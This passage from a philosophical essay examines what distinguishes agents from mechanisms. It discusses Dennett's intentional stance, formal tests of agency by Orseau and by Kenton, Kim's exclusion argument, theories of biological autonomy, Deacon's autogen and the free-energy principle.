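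*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's cases. Supposing that a stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a curved path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat can be described about equally well by its goal or by its mechanism. The third case is a game-playing computer, and the paper's example is the network in the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal can be stated briefly as winning at Go.

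Predictions made from Dennett's intentional stance can be wrong, whoever makes them. A Go program may fail to defend a threatened group of stones, for example, when someone predicts that it will. Critics who sometimes take Dennett to mean that agency depends entirely on the observer are therefore not quite fair to him. The observer's circumstances do affect which stance is worth taking, since someone with unlimited time and a complete physical description would never need the intentional one. Computer scientists have tried to replace the judgement about which stance to take with formal tests, and have since begun to measure goal-directedness in language models.

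### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's proposal into a calculation. They consider two kinds of hypothesis about a system. It may be a device, which follows a rule connecting inputs to outputs, or an agent, which chooses outputs that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed outputs if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals, and D is their probability if it is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

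They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. On the device hypothesis, each move depends only on what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. On the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable on the agent hypothesis than on the device hypothesis. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device hypothesis was much more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach.

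They also had the triangle move at random, and the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. Neither hypothesis explained the random path well, but the calculation allowed for no third possibility. A high probability therefore means only that one hypothesis explained the path better than the other, among the goals and rules the experimenter included.

If an observer records a thermostat for a week, the rule "heat when it is below twenty degrees" and the goal "keep the room close to twenty degrees" both predict every switch it makes. The probability that the thermostat is an agent then depends entirely on how much weight the observer gave each description beforehand. Orseau and colleagues discuss, as one option, giving a description L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which favours short descriptions. If the rule and the goal are equally long, the probability is 1/2. If the goal is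 one bit shorter, it rises to 2/3, and if the goal is ten bits shorter, to 99.9%. Dennett's thermostat has a probability close to 1/2, whereas the rule for AlphaGo's network is so long that the goal gets far more weight.

The length of a description depends on the language used, so two observers can give the same thermostat different scores. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. It is a reasonable measure of how useful the intentional stance is to a particular observer, but a less convincing test of whether the thermostat acts, because changing the observer's language doesn't change the thermostat.

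### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that an observer who considers only what a system does may mistake a rock for an agent. A rock of exactly the right size might block a pipe, and its behaviour would then be ideal for the goal of stopping the water. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy (the rule that determines what it does in each situation) if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent, because it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

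Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can choose to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it chose to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

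so it should choose right. Now suppose that the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. The two chances change places, and a mouse that has learned about the ice should choose left in order to end up on the right. If it does, its choice depends on what its choice brings about.

Experimenters can also use this method to distinguish ends from means. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice when they give it cheese equally often wherever it stands, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm for drawing such conclusions from a full set of experiments. They prove that it is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy available, which real animals do not always do.

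One way to apply the test to a thermostat is to replace its heater with a cooler. When the room falls to 18 degrees, the thermostat turns on the cooler, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat keeps doing this, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. For most programs that learn by reward, they similarly conclude that the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not once training stops.

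The homeostat does better than the thermostat on this test. When Ashby reversed a connection, he changed the effect of a unit's output, and the machine changed its settings until it was stable again. By the informal definition, at least, it is an agent without any help from its designer. A bacterium with a fixed response to sugar would not adapt if swimming towards sugar began to harm it, though later generations might. By the same test, the agent would then seem to be the bacterium together with natural selection, whereas biologists who say that bacteria act usually mean the bacterium itself.

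### Choosing a frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes in the model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this to agency in general. They divide Barandiaran's three conditions into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. Together, these choices make up a reference frame.

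A thermostat illustrates all four choices. Its boundary could enclose only the control on the wall, or the heater as well. Whether it is the source of its actions may depend on which variables the researcher includes, much as Kenton and colleagues got different answers with and without the designers. Its goal is also hard to settle, since even a broken thermostat that always sends the same signal behaves as if its goal were to send that signal. An observer can call a working thermostat adaptive because its output changes with the temperature, or fixed because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way. The thermostat is therefore an agent in some frames and not in others.

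Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they say a formal proof is still to come. But a measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A train's speed relative to the track differs from its speed relative to a passing car, yet both speeds have definite values, and only the speed relative to the track matters to someone standing on it. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which would give a reason to prefer some frames over others.

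Theorists of autonomy would object to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that an observer has to draw the boundary. Abel and colleagues support that assumption with two examples: a person holding a stick, which might or might not count as part of the person, and learning programs that a researcher can divide up in several ways. But a cell produces its own membrane, so one boundary seems physically better justified than the others. This objection works for a cell but less well for the farmer and the dairy herd.

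### Goals as basic facts about organisms

Some philosophers of biology accept that goals can be observed in behaviour but resist attributing agency to machines. On the ecological account, which Denis Walsh developed and Fulda discusses, a purposive system tends to reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points. It shows persistence when it stays on course despite a disturbance, and plasticity when it changes course to deal with one.

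Fulda's example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. The cheetah turned left because the gazelle did, and would have turned right if the gazelle had gone that way. A physiologist can explain which nerves and muscles turned the cheetah left. Its goal explains why it turned left and not right, because it had to turn left to catch the gazelle. For Walsh and Fulda, both explanations are correct and neither replaces the other. The goal also provides a norm, because a cheetah that turned the wrong way would be making a mistake. An amoeba hunting other single-celled creatures fits the same pattern, though its mechanisms are quite different, and so does a white blood cell chasing bacteria.

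A guided missile also shows persistence and plasticity. It follows an aircraft that swerves, and would have turned the other way if the aircraft had. Fulda accepts that missiles and thermostats are purposive, but says that their goals are derivative because designers fixed them. Organisms, in Fulda's view, have intrinsic goals, and only systems with intrinsic goals are agents. The cheetah and the missile therefore differ in where their goals come from, and persistence and plasticity alone do not reveal this difference.

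Fulda also sees a risk that the account treats goals as basic facts without explaining how a physical system comes to have them. He thinks theories of autonomy have the opposite weakness, since they describe the physical organization in detail but leave goals with nothing to explain. He proposes combining the two, so that biologists would first identify agents by what they do in their surroundings and then use closure of constraints to explain how organisms do it. This would tie agency to self-production after all, at least in organisms.

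### Whose goal it is

In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) argues that accounts of goal-directed behaviour based on feedback leave out the agent who has the goal. A torpedo steers towards a ship, but the goal of sinking the ship belongs to the crew that fired it. We understand what such devices are for by referring to the people who make and use them, so Nahas thinks it is a mistake to explain the purposes of organisms by comparing organisms with devices.

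Nahas builds on the ecological account and proposes that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life. An animal's goals of hiding from predators and finding food fit together, and both fit with how it grows and breeds. Hitting a ship does not fit with anything else a torpedo does, and the torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds.

A defender of the behavioural view can reply that observers know everything about a system's goals once they know what it pursues, how it would respond if things were different, and how it came to be that way. On this view, a goal that comes from outside can still be the system's own. A soldier who holds a bridge because an officer ordered it is acting, even though the officer chose the goal. Nahas might answer that the soldier has reasons for obeying and could refuse, whereas a torpedo could not. The defender can accept this, because weighing one goal against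 another and sometimes refusing an order are also behaviours that experiments can detect.

Kenton and colleagues' test also gives a partial answer to the question of whose goal it is. If someone reverses the effect of a heater, the thermostat carries on as before and the manufacturer has to redesign it, so the goal of a warm room belongs to the people involved. The homeostat makes the change itself when someone reverses one of its connections, so by this criterion stability is the machine's own goal.

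Critics will find that hard to believe, because it makes no difference to the homeostat whether its magnets stay near the centre. Defenders can ask what such a difference would be, other than more behaviour of the same kind. Theorists of autonomy answer that a cell stops existing if it fails to regulate itself, whereas a homeostat continues to exist even if it never finds a stable setting.

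## Whether the whole causes anything its parts do not

The molecules in a cell obey the same physical laws as the magnets in a homeostat. If those laws account for everything the molecules do, it is unclear what the cell as a whole causes that its molecules do not. This is a problem for Ellis and Newton, Juarrero and the theorists of autonomy, because they all hold that an organised whole acts.

### The exclusion argument

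Kim's exclusion argument is the best-known reason for thinking that the whole causes nothing its parts do not. Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, considers how one mental state could cause another, such as a pain making someone annoyed. The annoyance depends on a brain state that guarantees it whatever happened earlier. So the pain can cause the annoyance only by causing that brain state. But the pain itself depends on an earlier brain state, which was already enough to cause the later one. The pain therefore seems to cause nothing that the earlier brain state does not.

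The same reasoning applies to R, the pattern in Ellis and Newton's theory. They hold that R secures an outcome O by arranging background conditions so that one physical substratum can carry it if another fails. Let T be the complete micro-state shortly before this happens, meaning the state of every particle in the system and in whatever will affect it. The argument against them is then:

1. R's arranging of the conditions consists entirely of micro-events.
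2. Every micro-event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause (causal closure).
3. So T is sufficient for the new conditions, for the substratum that then carries R, and for O.
4. R is not the same thing as T, because many different micro-states could carry R.
5. If T is sufficient for O, nothing distinct from T causes O, unless O has two separate sufficient causes, like the death of someone whom two gunmen shoot at the same moment.
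6. O does not regularly have two such causes.
7. So R does not cause O.

The third step assumes that T determines what happens next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* notes that closure can also allow for chance, in which case physical causes fix the probability of each effect. R would still make no difference, because the physical causes would already fix those probabilities.

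In the invented cell that lives on three sugars, R is the cell's metabolism and O is its survival. When only the second sugar is present, the cell survives by opening the second channel. In a real cell, such a change might start when a sugar molecule binds to a protein that then affects which genes the cell uses. The second chain of reactions is not sufficient for survival without an open channel, but T, which includes the sugar, the protein, the genes and the channel, is sufficient.

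Ellis and Newton answer that R is necessary and sufficient for O given the conditions that R does not control, whereas no single substratum is. But a single substratum is too weak an alternative to compare with R. If R includes the cell's ability to open channels, the physical side of the comparison should include the molecules that open them. Those molecules and the chains of reactions are together sufficient for O under the same outside conditions.

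The phrase "conditions that R controls" also assumes part of what Ellis and Newton need to prove. Kim would say that molecules control the channels and that R merely accompanies them. "Conditions that vary with R" would be neutral, but an argument in those terms doesn't show that R causes the variation. R and T still differ in one way. The cell could not have survived without its metabolism, but it would have survived if one water molecule had been somewhere else. So R is necessary for O and T is not, and the best defence of Ellis and Newton starts from this difference.

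The philosopher Fred Dretske also tried to find a role for the mind in setting up background conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes his example of a thermostat. Cool air triggers the furnace only because someone has wired the thermostat to it. Dretske called the wiring a structuring cause. He thought that learning similarly connects an animal's inner representations to its movements, and that the content of those representations helps explain why the connections formed. Kim objected that if this structuring cause is irreducibly mental, it violates closure, and if it is not, the exclusion problem returns. Ellis and Newton face the same choice about R.

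### What Kim allows wholes to do

Kim accepts that complex systems bring new causal powers into the world. *Making Sense of Emergence* (Kim 1999) gives the example of a one-kilogram vase that falls from an office window, scattering air molecules on the way down and shattering on the pavement. No part of the vase has a mass of one kilogram, so the vase has causal powers that none of its parts has.

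Whether a whole causes anything beyond what its parts cause depends on whether "its parts" means each part alone or all of them as arranged. A cell can do many things that no single molecule can. The exclusion argument is about whether the cell can cause anything that its molecules, arranged as they are, are not together sufficient to cause.

Kim also distinguishes between a whole affecting its parts at the same instant and affecting them later. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry compared consciousness to an eddy that carries drops of water along with it. Kim replies that an eddy is just water molecules moving in a certain pattern. If the eddy exists at a given instant only because each molecule is moving as it is, it cannot also cause that motion at the same instant. Affecting the parts later involves no such circularity. Someone who walks to the kitchen for a drink takes all their organs with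 them, and Kim finds nothing mysterious in this. Ellis and Newton need only the later kind of effect, because R at one time arranges conditions for a later time. They can therefore avoid the charge of circularity, but not the exclusion argument.

Kim offers a way to restore R's causal role by reducing R. In his example, biologists first defined a gene by its job, which is to pass characteristics from parents to offspring, and then discovered that DNA does that job. A particular gene therefore has all the causal powers of the DNA it consists of. If R is likewise whatever arrangement keeps the cell's metabolism going, then R on a given day is the arrangement of molecules that does so on that day, and it causes exactly what that arrangement causes.

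Sydney Shoemaker's proposal is similar but stops short of identity. He argues that a mental property has some of the causal powers of the physical property that realises it. The Stanford entry compares this with Gus stepping on Lilian's toe. Both Gus and his foot hurt her, but they don't compete as causes, because the foot is part of Gus. On this view R helps to cause O, through causal powers it shares with its substratum.

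*Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block, 2003) considers whether the exclusion argument would make all causation above the level of fundamental physics an illusion. That would be a problem for anyone who uses the argument to claim that chemical reactions in the cell, rather than R, cause what happens. Those reactions involve enzymes, and an enzyme, like R, can consist of slightly different particles in slightly different positions. If that is a reason to deny that R causes anything, it seems to be a reason to deny that enzymes do.

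### Causes as difference-makers

The best reply to Kim is to reject his fifth premise, that a sufficient cause excludes any other. On this view, a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect, and a sufficient condition may include much that makes no difference.

Stephen Yablo introduced the standard example in 1992. Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thinks that the target's being red caused her to peck and that its being scarlet did not. A cause should be what Yablo calls "proportional" to its effect, and scarlet is too specific because she would also have pecked at crimson.

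A cause can also be too general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to Yablo about traffic lights. Red and green lights are both coloured, but drivers stop at one and go at the other, so being coloured seems irrelevant to what they do. The requirement of proportionality can handle this case, because "red" distinguishes the lights that stop drivers from those that don't, and "coloured" does not.

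According to James Woodward, one thing causes another, roughly, if an intervention that changes the first, without affecting the second by any other route, would change the second. If an experimenter repaints Sophie's target crimson, she still pecks, but if the experimenter repaints it green, she stops. Likewise, blocking the first chain of reactions in the invented cell makes no difference to its survival when another sugar is available, but shutting down its whole metabolism kills it.

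Christian List and Peter Menzies apply this idea directly to Kim's principle. On their account, F makes a difference to G when two conditions hold:

if F were present, G would be present

if F were absent, G would be absent

On this account of causation, List and Menzies conclude in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that the principle holds in some cases and fails in others. It fails in Sophie's case. If her target had not been scarlet, it might still have been another shade of red, and she would have pecked anyway, so its being scarlet does not meet the second condition. For a pigeon trained to peck only at scarlet, the difference-maker would be the target's being scarlet rather than its being red, because a red target might have been crimson, and the pigeon would have ignored it.

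Both outcomes occur in the cell. Suppose it uses the first sugar whenever that sugar is present. If the other two are missing, the cell would die without its first chain of reactions, so both R and that chain make a difference to its survival. If another sugar is also present, the cell would switch to it, so only R makes a difference. Of the days when the cell lives on the first sugar, both of the others are missing on 0.4², or 16%. On the other 84%, R is a cause of the cell's survival and the chain of reactions that feeds it is not.

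T does even worse by this standard. If T had been absent, the most similar alternative would have been a trivially different micro-state, and the cell would still have survived. So R causes O and T does not, which reverses Kim's conclusion.

This is a good result for Ellis and Newton, but it does not give R an extra power. Let r be the rule that sorts micro-states into those that carry R and those that do not. On days when there is at least one usable sugar,

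R = r(T)

O = h(R) = h(r(T))

where h is the rule connecting R with O. Because O depends on T only through R, someone who knows whether the cell has R can already predict whether it will survive, and learning the exact position of every molecule would not improve the prediction. So R is the right variable to cite. But T settles whether R is present. Two cells with the same T cannot differ in R, and they cannot differ in whether they survive.

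A critic can also reject the account of causation. On the rival view that causes produce their effects, the light that entered Sophie's eye came from a scarlet surface, and every red thing in the room was some particular shade of red. The scarlet surface therefore produced her pecking, and the fact that her pecking did not depend on the exact shade concerns how to explain it. Woodward's own position is modest. He answers the objection that a complete physical description might satisfy proportionality best by saying that nobody ever has such a description.

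Even if List and Menzies are right, their account does not separate acting from reacting, because it also counts as causes many organised wholes that nobody thinks of as agents. The weather station's controller keeps running when one source of electricity fails, so whether it is running makes a difference to the outcome, while the solar panel often does not. Similarly, the position of a thermostat's dial explains a room's temperature better than the exact arrangement of atoms in the dial does.

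### Levels, constraints and equations

Bunge objects to the idea that wholes act on their parts, but for a different reason from Kim's. As Juarrero quotes him, he argued that a level of organisation is a set, and therefore a concept, so one level cannot command or obey another. The set of all cells, for example, cannot push anything. He concluded that "all talk of interlevel action is elliptical or metaphorical".

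Juarrero answers that complex systems have proved Bunge wrong. She says that when parts organise themselves into a whole, new kinds of cause and new laws appear, and the whole regulates its parts by constraining them. She adds that anyone who denies this because the whole does not push its parts is assuming that all causes work like colliding billiard balls.

Bunge is right about levels, but a cell is a thing, not a level, so his point doesn't show that a cell cannot affect its molecules. Juarrero is right that causes need not push, but her appeal to new laws is less convincing. In a heated liquid, the equations of fluid motion are the same below and above the threshold at which convection begins, and physicists use them to calculate that threshold. The liquid behaves differently above it because the same laws apply in new conditions. Constraints do not obviously involve anything beyond the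 parts either. When a rod joins two coins so that they always land the same way up, the rod and each coin constrain the other coin.

The philosopher Tjeerd van de Laar has examined the family of theories to which Juarrero's belongs. These theories treat the brain as a dynamical system, whose state changes according to mathematical equations, and hold that its large-scale activity governs local events. He argues that their main weakness is the lack of a clear metaphysics, meaning that they do not explain what kind of thing the large-scale activity is or what it means for it to govern local events.

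A small model shows why the equations cannot settle this. Suppose three heart cells beat at 60, 66 and 78 beats a minute, and at each step every cell moves halfway towards the average rate of the group. If xᵢ is the rate of one cell and m is the average, then

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + ½(m(t) − xᵢ(t))

The average is 68, so after one step the rates are 64, 67 and 73. The equation makes it look as if the whole group, through m, controls each cell. But m is only the sum of the three rates divided by three. Substituting that sum for m gives

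xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + ⅙ Σ(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

where the sum runs over all three cells. This equation mentions only individual cells affecting one another, and it gives exactly the same rates. For the first cell, the differences are 0, 6 and 18, which add up to 24, and a sixth of 24 is the 4 beats it gains. The equation with m is easier to use, especially for a million cells, but its success is no evidence that the average has any influence of its own.

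Van de Laar suggested that Carl Gillett's framework might supply the missing metaphysics. Gillett (2002) gives a coherent account of properties with new powers of their own, but the account apparently requires denying that physics is causally complete. Ellis cannot use this framework without giving up his view that atoms in the brain obey the same causal principles as atoms elsewhere.

### Whether ends do any work

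Another objection concerns intentions in particular. Suppose Sid climbs a hill because he wants to. On several dynamical theories, Juarrero's among them, his intention either depends on or is the way the organisation of his body constrains its parts. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami object in *Making mind matter with irruption theory* that the constraints alone would then be enough to get Sid up the hill. An intention has an end, which Sid can achieve or fail to achieve, but a constraint as such has no end, so it would make no difference that he was trying to reach the top.

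One reply is that if the intention and the constraint are the same thing, they cannot compete as causes, just as water and H₂O cannot compete as the cause of a fire going out. This preserves the intention's role as a cause, but it does not fully answer Froese and his colleagues, whose concern is the features that make something an intention. The Stanford entry describes a vending machine that accepts a genuine quarter and would also accept a good counterfeit. The quarter causes the machine to work, but its having come from a United States mint contributes nothing. The meaning of an intention might likewise contribute nothing to what the intention causes. This is a serious difficulty for Juarrero, who counts behaviour as action only if it flows from an intention because of what the intention means.

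Froese and colleagues propose a strict test called the participation criterion. Behaviour directed at an end must in principle be measurably different from behaviour that is not, in a way that physiology does not already explain. They speculate that ends make the body's activity less predictable and so nudge the organism towards the end state. They also suggest that quantum indeterminism may allow this.

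Randomness alone doesn't let a purpose make a difference without violating closure. Suppose that physical causes give a nerve cell a 30% chance of firing. If Sid's purpose raises the chance to 40%, then the physical causes did not fix the probability, and even the version of closure that allows for chance is false. If the chance stays at 30%, his purpose has made no difference. Experiments could count against Froese and colleagues' proposal, which is an advantage. But a theory can fail their test and still be right about action, because the test assumes that physiology cannot explain ends.

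Ellis and Newton are open to the opposite charge, that they have made the mind too physical. They write that certain physical features, combined in the right way, will inevitably entail consciousness. They compare this to discovering that Clark Kent is Superman, where two names with different meanings refer to the same man. Hanna points out that this seems to make mental properties identical with physical ones, which would be the reductive physicalism their theory is supposed to avoid. He also notes that elsewhere they claim only that the mental and the physical are inseparable, and deny that anyone could deduce consciousness from physical facts. He thinks they could escape the problem by adopting his view that living creatures have a single nature that is both mental and physical.

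Hanna's worry matters more for their theory of consciousness than for their theory of action. If R is identical with a physical process on each occasion, the exclusion argument fails at its fourth premise, and R causes whatever that process causes. Hanna thinks R solves Kim's problem, because it places the mind among the physical processes of a living animal. But this solution makes R a cause by making it physical, which is no reason to think R can do more than T.

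Hanna suggests that living processes differ from mechanical ones because no computer could calculate them. Even if he is right, this does not affect the exclusion argument, because T could be sufficient for what happens next without any computer being able to calculate it.

### Which claims about action need a further power

A philosopher can accept that T is sufficient for O and still distinguish acting from reacting, because the exclusion argument contrasts a whole with its own parts, whereas the distinction between action and reaction contrasts a system with its surroundings. A person's jump and a fall caused by the wind both have complete physical causes, but those of the jump run through the person's muscles and brain, while the main causes of the fall are outside the person. The molecules that make up the wish to jump are part of the person, so they are not an outside trigger.

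Much of what the theories of action claim can therefore still be true. A cell can regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, and its membrane, ribosomes and enzymes can maintain one another, through ordinary causation among its parts. An intention can guide a movement from beginning to end if the intention is a brain state that lasts that long. Ellis and Newton can still say that an outcome depends more on the pattern than on any one substratum, and that some systems keep an outcome steady by replacing the substratum that carries it. According to the Stanford entry, some philosophers go further and deny that explaining an action requires mental causes.

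Other claims do need T to be insufficient. The early emergentist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that physical events run a different course when life is present. If he meant only that molecules in a cell have different neighbours from molecules in a puddle, everyone can agree. If he meant that the molecules depart from what physical laws and their arrangement would produce, his claim implies that closure is false. So does the view that a person's purposes change the probabilities that physical causes have fixed. Steward's claim that agents could not exist in a fully determined world also requires T to leave more than one outcome open, but chance could make that so without the whole having any new power.

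Ellis and Newton sometimes write as though R acts only if it does something that no physical process is sufficient to cause. They cannot claim this because they accept closure, and their account of action does not need it. They also cannot argue that a self-repairing robot only reacts on the grounds that its circuits are sufficient to cause everything it does. That may be true of the robot, but if closure holds, a person's nerve cells and the rest of their body are also sufficient to cause everything the person does.

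## Whether self-maintenance gives a system goals

Even a complete physical explanation of what a cell does leaves open whether the cell can do it well or badly. Theorists of autonomy think it can, because much of what a cell does keeps the cell in existence. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, set out this argument in detail. If S is a system and Y is something it does, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

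1. S does Y.
2. Y helps to maintain conditions without which S would not exist.
3. So S continues to exist partly because it does Y.
4. The conditions of S's existence are therefore the goal of Y.
5. S must do Y or cease to exist, so doing Y is a norm for S, and S fails by its own standard if it does not do it.

Mossio and Bich hold that an organism's goal and its existence are the same thing, so nobody outside the organism has to supply the goal. A heart, for example, circulates blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body in turn maintains the heart. A knife, by contrast, is for cutting, and that purpose comes from the people who make and use knives. On this account, a future event doesn't have to cause a present one either, because each day's heartbeats help keep the heart going until the next day.

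The first three steps are ordinary causal claims, and the dispute begins at the fourth. Everything an organism does has many effects, so a theorist needs a reason for treating only some of them as goals. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, points out that hearts are necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulation, but nobody thinks heart attacks are their purpose. Mossio and Bich can answer that circulation helps explain why hearts continue to exist, while heart attacks do not.

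That answer gives the right effect, but it does not show that the heart ought to produce it, even in the modest sense that the heart fails if it doesn't. A drought can help to prolong itself, because dry soil leaves less moisture to form rain. Few people would conclude that a drought is trying to last and fails when rain comes.

### Flames, crystals and chemical loops

Mossio and Bich try to exclude such cases by requiring a system to produce some of the constraints that make its own activity possible, as organisms do through closure of constraints. In the water cycle, clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, and rivers fill the seas from which new clouds form. But the water is channelled by the slope of the ground, which the cycle does not produce. Rivers do cut their own beds, but the cycle would exist even if they didn't. Mossio and Bich therefore deny that the water cycle has a goal.

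A candle flame is harder to exclude. Mossio and Bich quote the philosopher Mark Bickhard's description of how a flame keeps itself going. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning and turns wax into vapour, which fuels it. The heat also makes air rise, which draws in fresh oxygen and carries away waste. Some theorists conclude that a flame helps maintain its own conditions, while others think the candle and the surrounding air determine everything it does.

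Mossio and Bich leave open whether flames constrain themselves, but they accept that if flames do, then flames have goals. Such systems would be "minimally teleological", because they produce a single constraint and have no parts with different functions. This is consistent, but it means a flame would fail by its own standard when someone blew it out. It also means the five steps alone do not separate organisms from flames. Only closure does that, and Mossio and Bich need to explain why closure makes an organism's norms more genuine than a flame's, and not just more complicated.

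García-Valdecasas's first objection concerns autocatalysis, in which molecules speed up one another's production in a loop. This seems to be a clear case of self-production. In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis" for the self-producing organisation of living things. They excluded autocatalytic loops because such loops do not make their own containers. García-Valdecasas considers the exclusion arbitrary, since Maturana and Varela defined life by how its processes depend on one another, whatever the materials.

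The boundary is more important than he allows. A membrane keeps the molecules close enough to react, so it contributes to the organisation and is not just another material. He also suggests that snow crystals might count as autopoietic, but a finished crystal can last in the cold without doing anything to maintain itself, so it does not even satisfy the second step. The chemical loop and the flame are better counterexamples.

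### Who benefits

García-Valdecasas's second objection is that a goal requires a beneficiary, and theories of autonomy do not identify one. The chemical loop produces new molecules of each type, but the molecules that started the process gain nothing from this. The types and the set persist, but he regards these as abstractions, which cannot benefit. He thinks theorists of autonomy assume without argument that an organism's constraints work for the good of an individual.

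They could reply that the organism is the beneficiary, since it is what survives. But if "benefits" only means "continues to exist", this reply restates the third step. If "benefits" means more than that, they have to explain what else is good for a bacterium, and the argument from self-maintenance does not provide an answer.

His third objection is that self-organising processes tend to destroy the conditions they depend on. According to the principle of maximum entropy production, they use up the differences in energy or material that drive them as fast as possible. A candle flame consumes its wax. Convection rolls carry heat upwards and so reduce the temperature difference that drives them, unless a heater keeps restoring it.

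A flame's activity keeps it alight for now but also brings it closer to going out, so survival is no better a candidate for its goal than burning up the candle. This is a good reason to doubt that flames have goals. The objection is less damaging to Mossio and Bich's account of organisms. Organisms also use up their food, but many store it, look for more or slow down when it is scarce.

### Deacon's teleodynamics

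García-Valdecasas prefers Terrence Deacon's 2012 theory of teleodynamics. Deacon holds that goals arise when two or more self-organising processes become linked, so that each supports the others and stops them from exhausting what they all need. He illustrates this with the autogen, a hypothetical object that resembles a virus but can copy itself without a host cell.

The autogen combines a chemical loop with the kind of self-assembly that forms virus shells, in which molecules fit together because of their shape. Without shells, the loop would keep using up raw materials and its molecules would drift apart, while shells would stop forming without a fresh supply of shell molecules. In the autogen, the loop produces these molecules as a by-product, so shells tend to form where the loop is running fastest and to close around its molecules. A closed shell shuts out raw materials, which stops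 the reactions. If something breaks the shell where there is enough raw material, the reactions start again and produce a new shell. If the contents scatter, they may form more than one new autogen.

The shell keeps the loop from using up the raw material needed for repairs. Suppose, for example, that there are 127 units of raw material, and a loop uses 1 unit in the first minute and twice as much in each minute after that. Without a shell, it uses everything in seven minutes (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127). If a shell closes after four minutes, the loop has used only 15 units, and 112 remain for repairs.

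The autogen differs from a flame, which burns until its fuel is gone and cannot relight itself. García-Valdecasas says that the beneficiary is the whole that the linked processes preserve. He identifies the self with the physical arrangement that maintains the capacity for self-repair and self-regulation. This is his reply to the possible objection that his account is circular because it defines the self by what benefits it and the benefit by the self.

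His reply avoids the circle, but the autogen still has no obvious norm. He distinguishes explaining what something requires from explaining what it is for. By that distinction, showing that the shell makes later repairs possible does not establish that it is there for the sake of repairs. He also says that self-repair and self-regulation require constant work, whereas a closed autogen can be inert until something outside breaks it. Its rebuilding then looks like a reaction to the break. Deacon's model is a valuable account of how chemistry could begin to preserve its own organisation, but it makes the step from preservation to purpose no easier than Mossio and Bich do.

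### The free-energy principle

According to the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since 2005, a living system survives by staying in the states that are most likely for a system of its kind. A fish is nearly always in water, so being on land is improbable for it, or "surprising" in a technical sense. *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) quotes Friston's advice to organisms: "avoid surprises and you will last longer". The surprise of a sensory input o with probability p(o) is −ln p(o), which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Free energy is F = −ln p(o) + D, where D measures how far the system's estimate of what caused the input is from the best possible estimate. D is never negative, so surprise never exceeds F. A system can reduce F by improving its estimate or by acting to get more likely inputs, as a stranded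 fish does when it flips back into the water.

If this principle explains purpose, then a drive to survive is a tendency to remain in likely states. Nave objects in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that the principle applies to any stable inanimate system. A rock on a beach stays within a narrow range of shapes and temperatures for centuries, but it does nothing to achieve this and has no interest in lasting. Mossio and Bich's argument at least excludes the rock, because the rock's existence does not result from its own activity.

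Stability is also a poor description of organisms. An animal keeps its form only by continually replacing its materials, and a caterpillar gives up even its form when it becomes a butterfly. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, similarly argue that a living system's disorganisation allows it to reorganise in ways nobody could have listed in advance. Nave herself finds closure of constraints more promising, according to The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*

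Some defenders of the principle distinguish systems by how far ahead they can predict. Unlike a rock, an animal may model the future consequences of its own behaviour. This is a reasonable way to exclude rocks, but it explains purpose mainly by the ability to predict, and the tendency to remain in likely states contributes little.

### Goals that threaten survival

Besides giving goals to too many things, self-maintenance seems to leave out many of the goals that people have. A prisoner on hunger strike refuses food for weeks to change a government's policy. A soldier covers a grenade to save others, and a painter neglects sleep and meals to finish a picture. Each of them pursues a goal even though doing so harms their own body. If survival were the only standard, giving up a hunger strike would count as success, and the most determined striker would be failing most badly.

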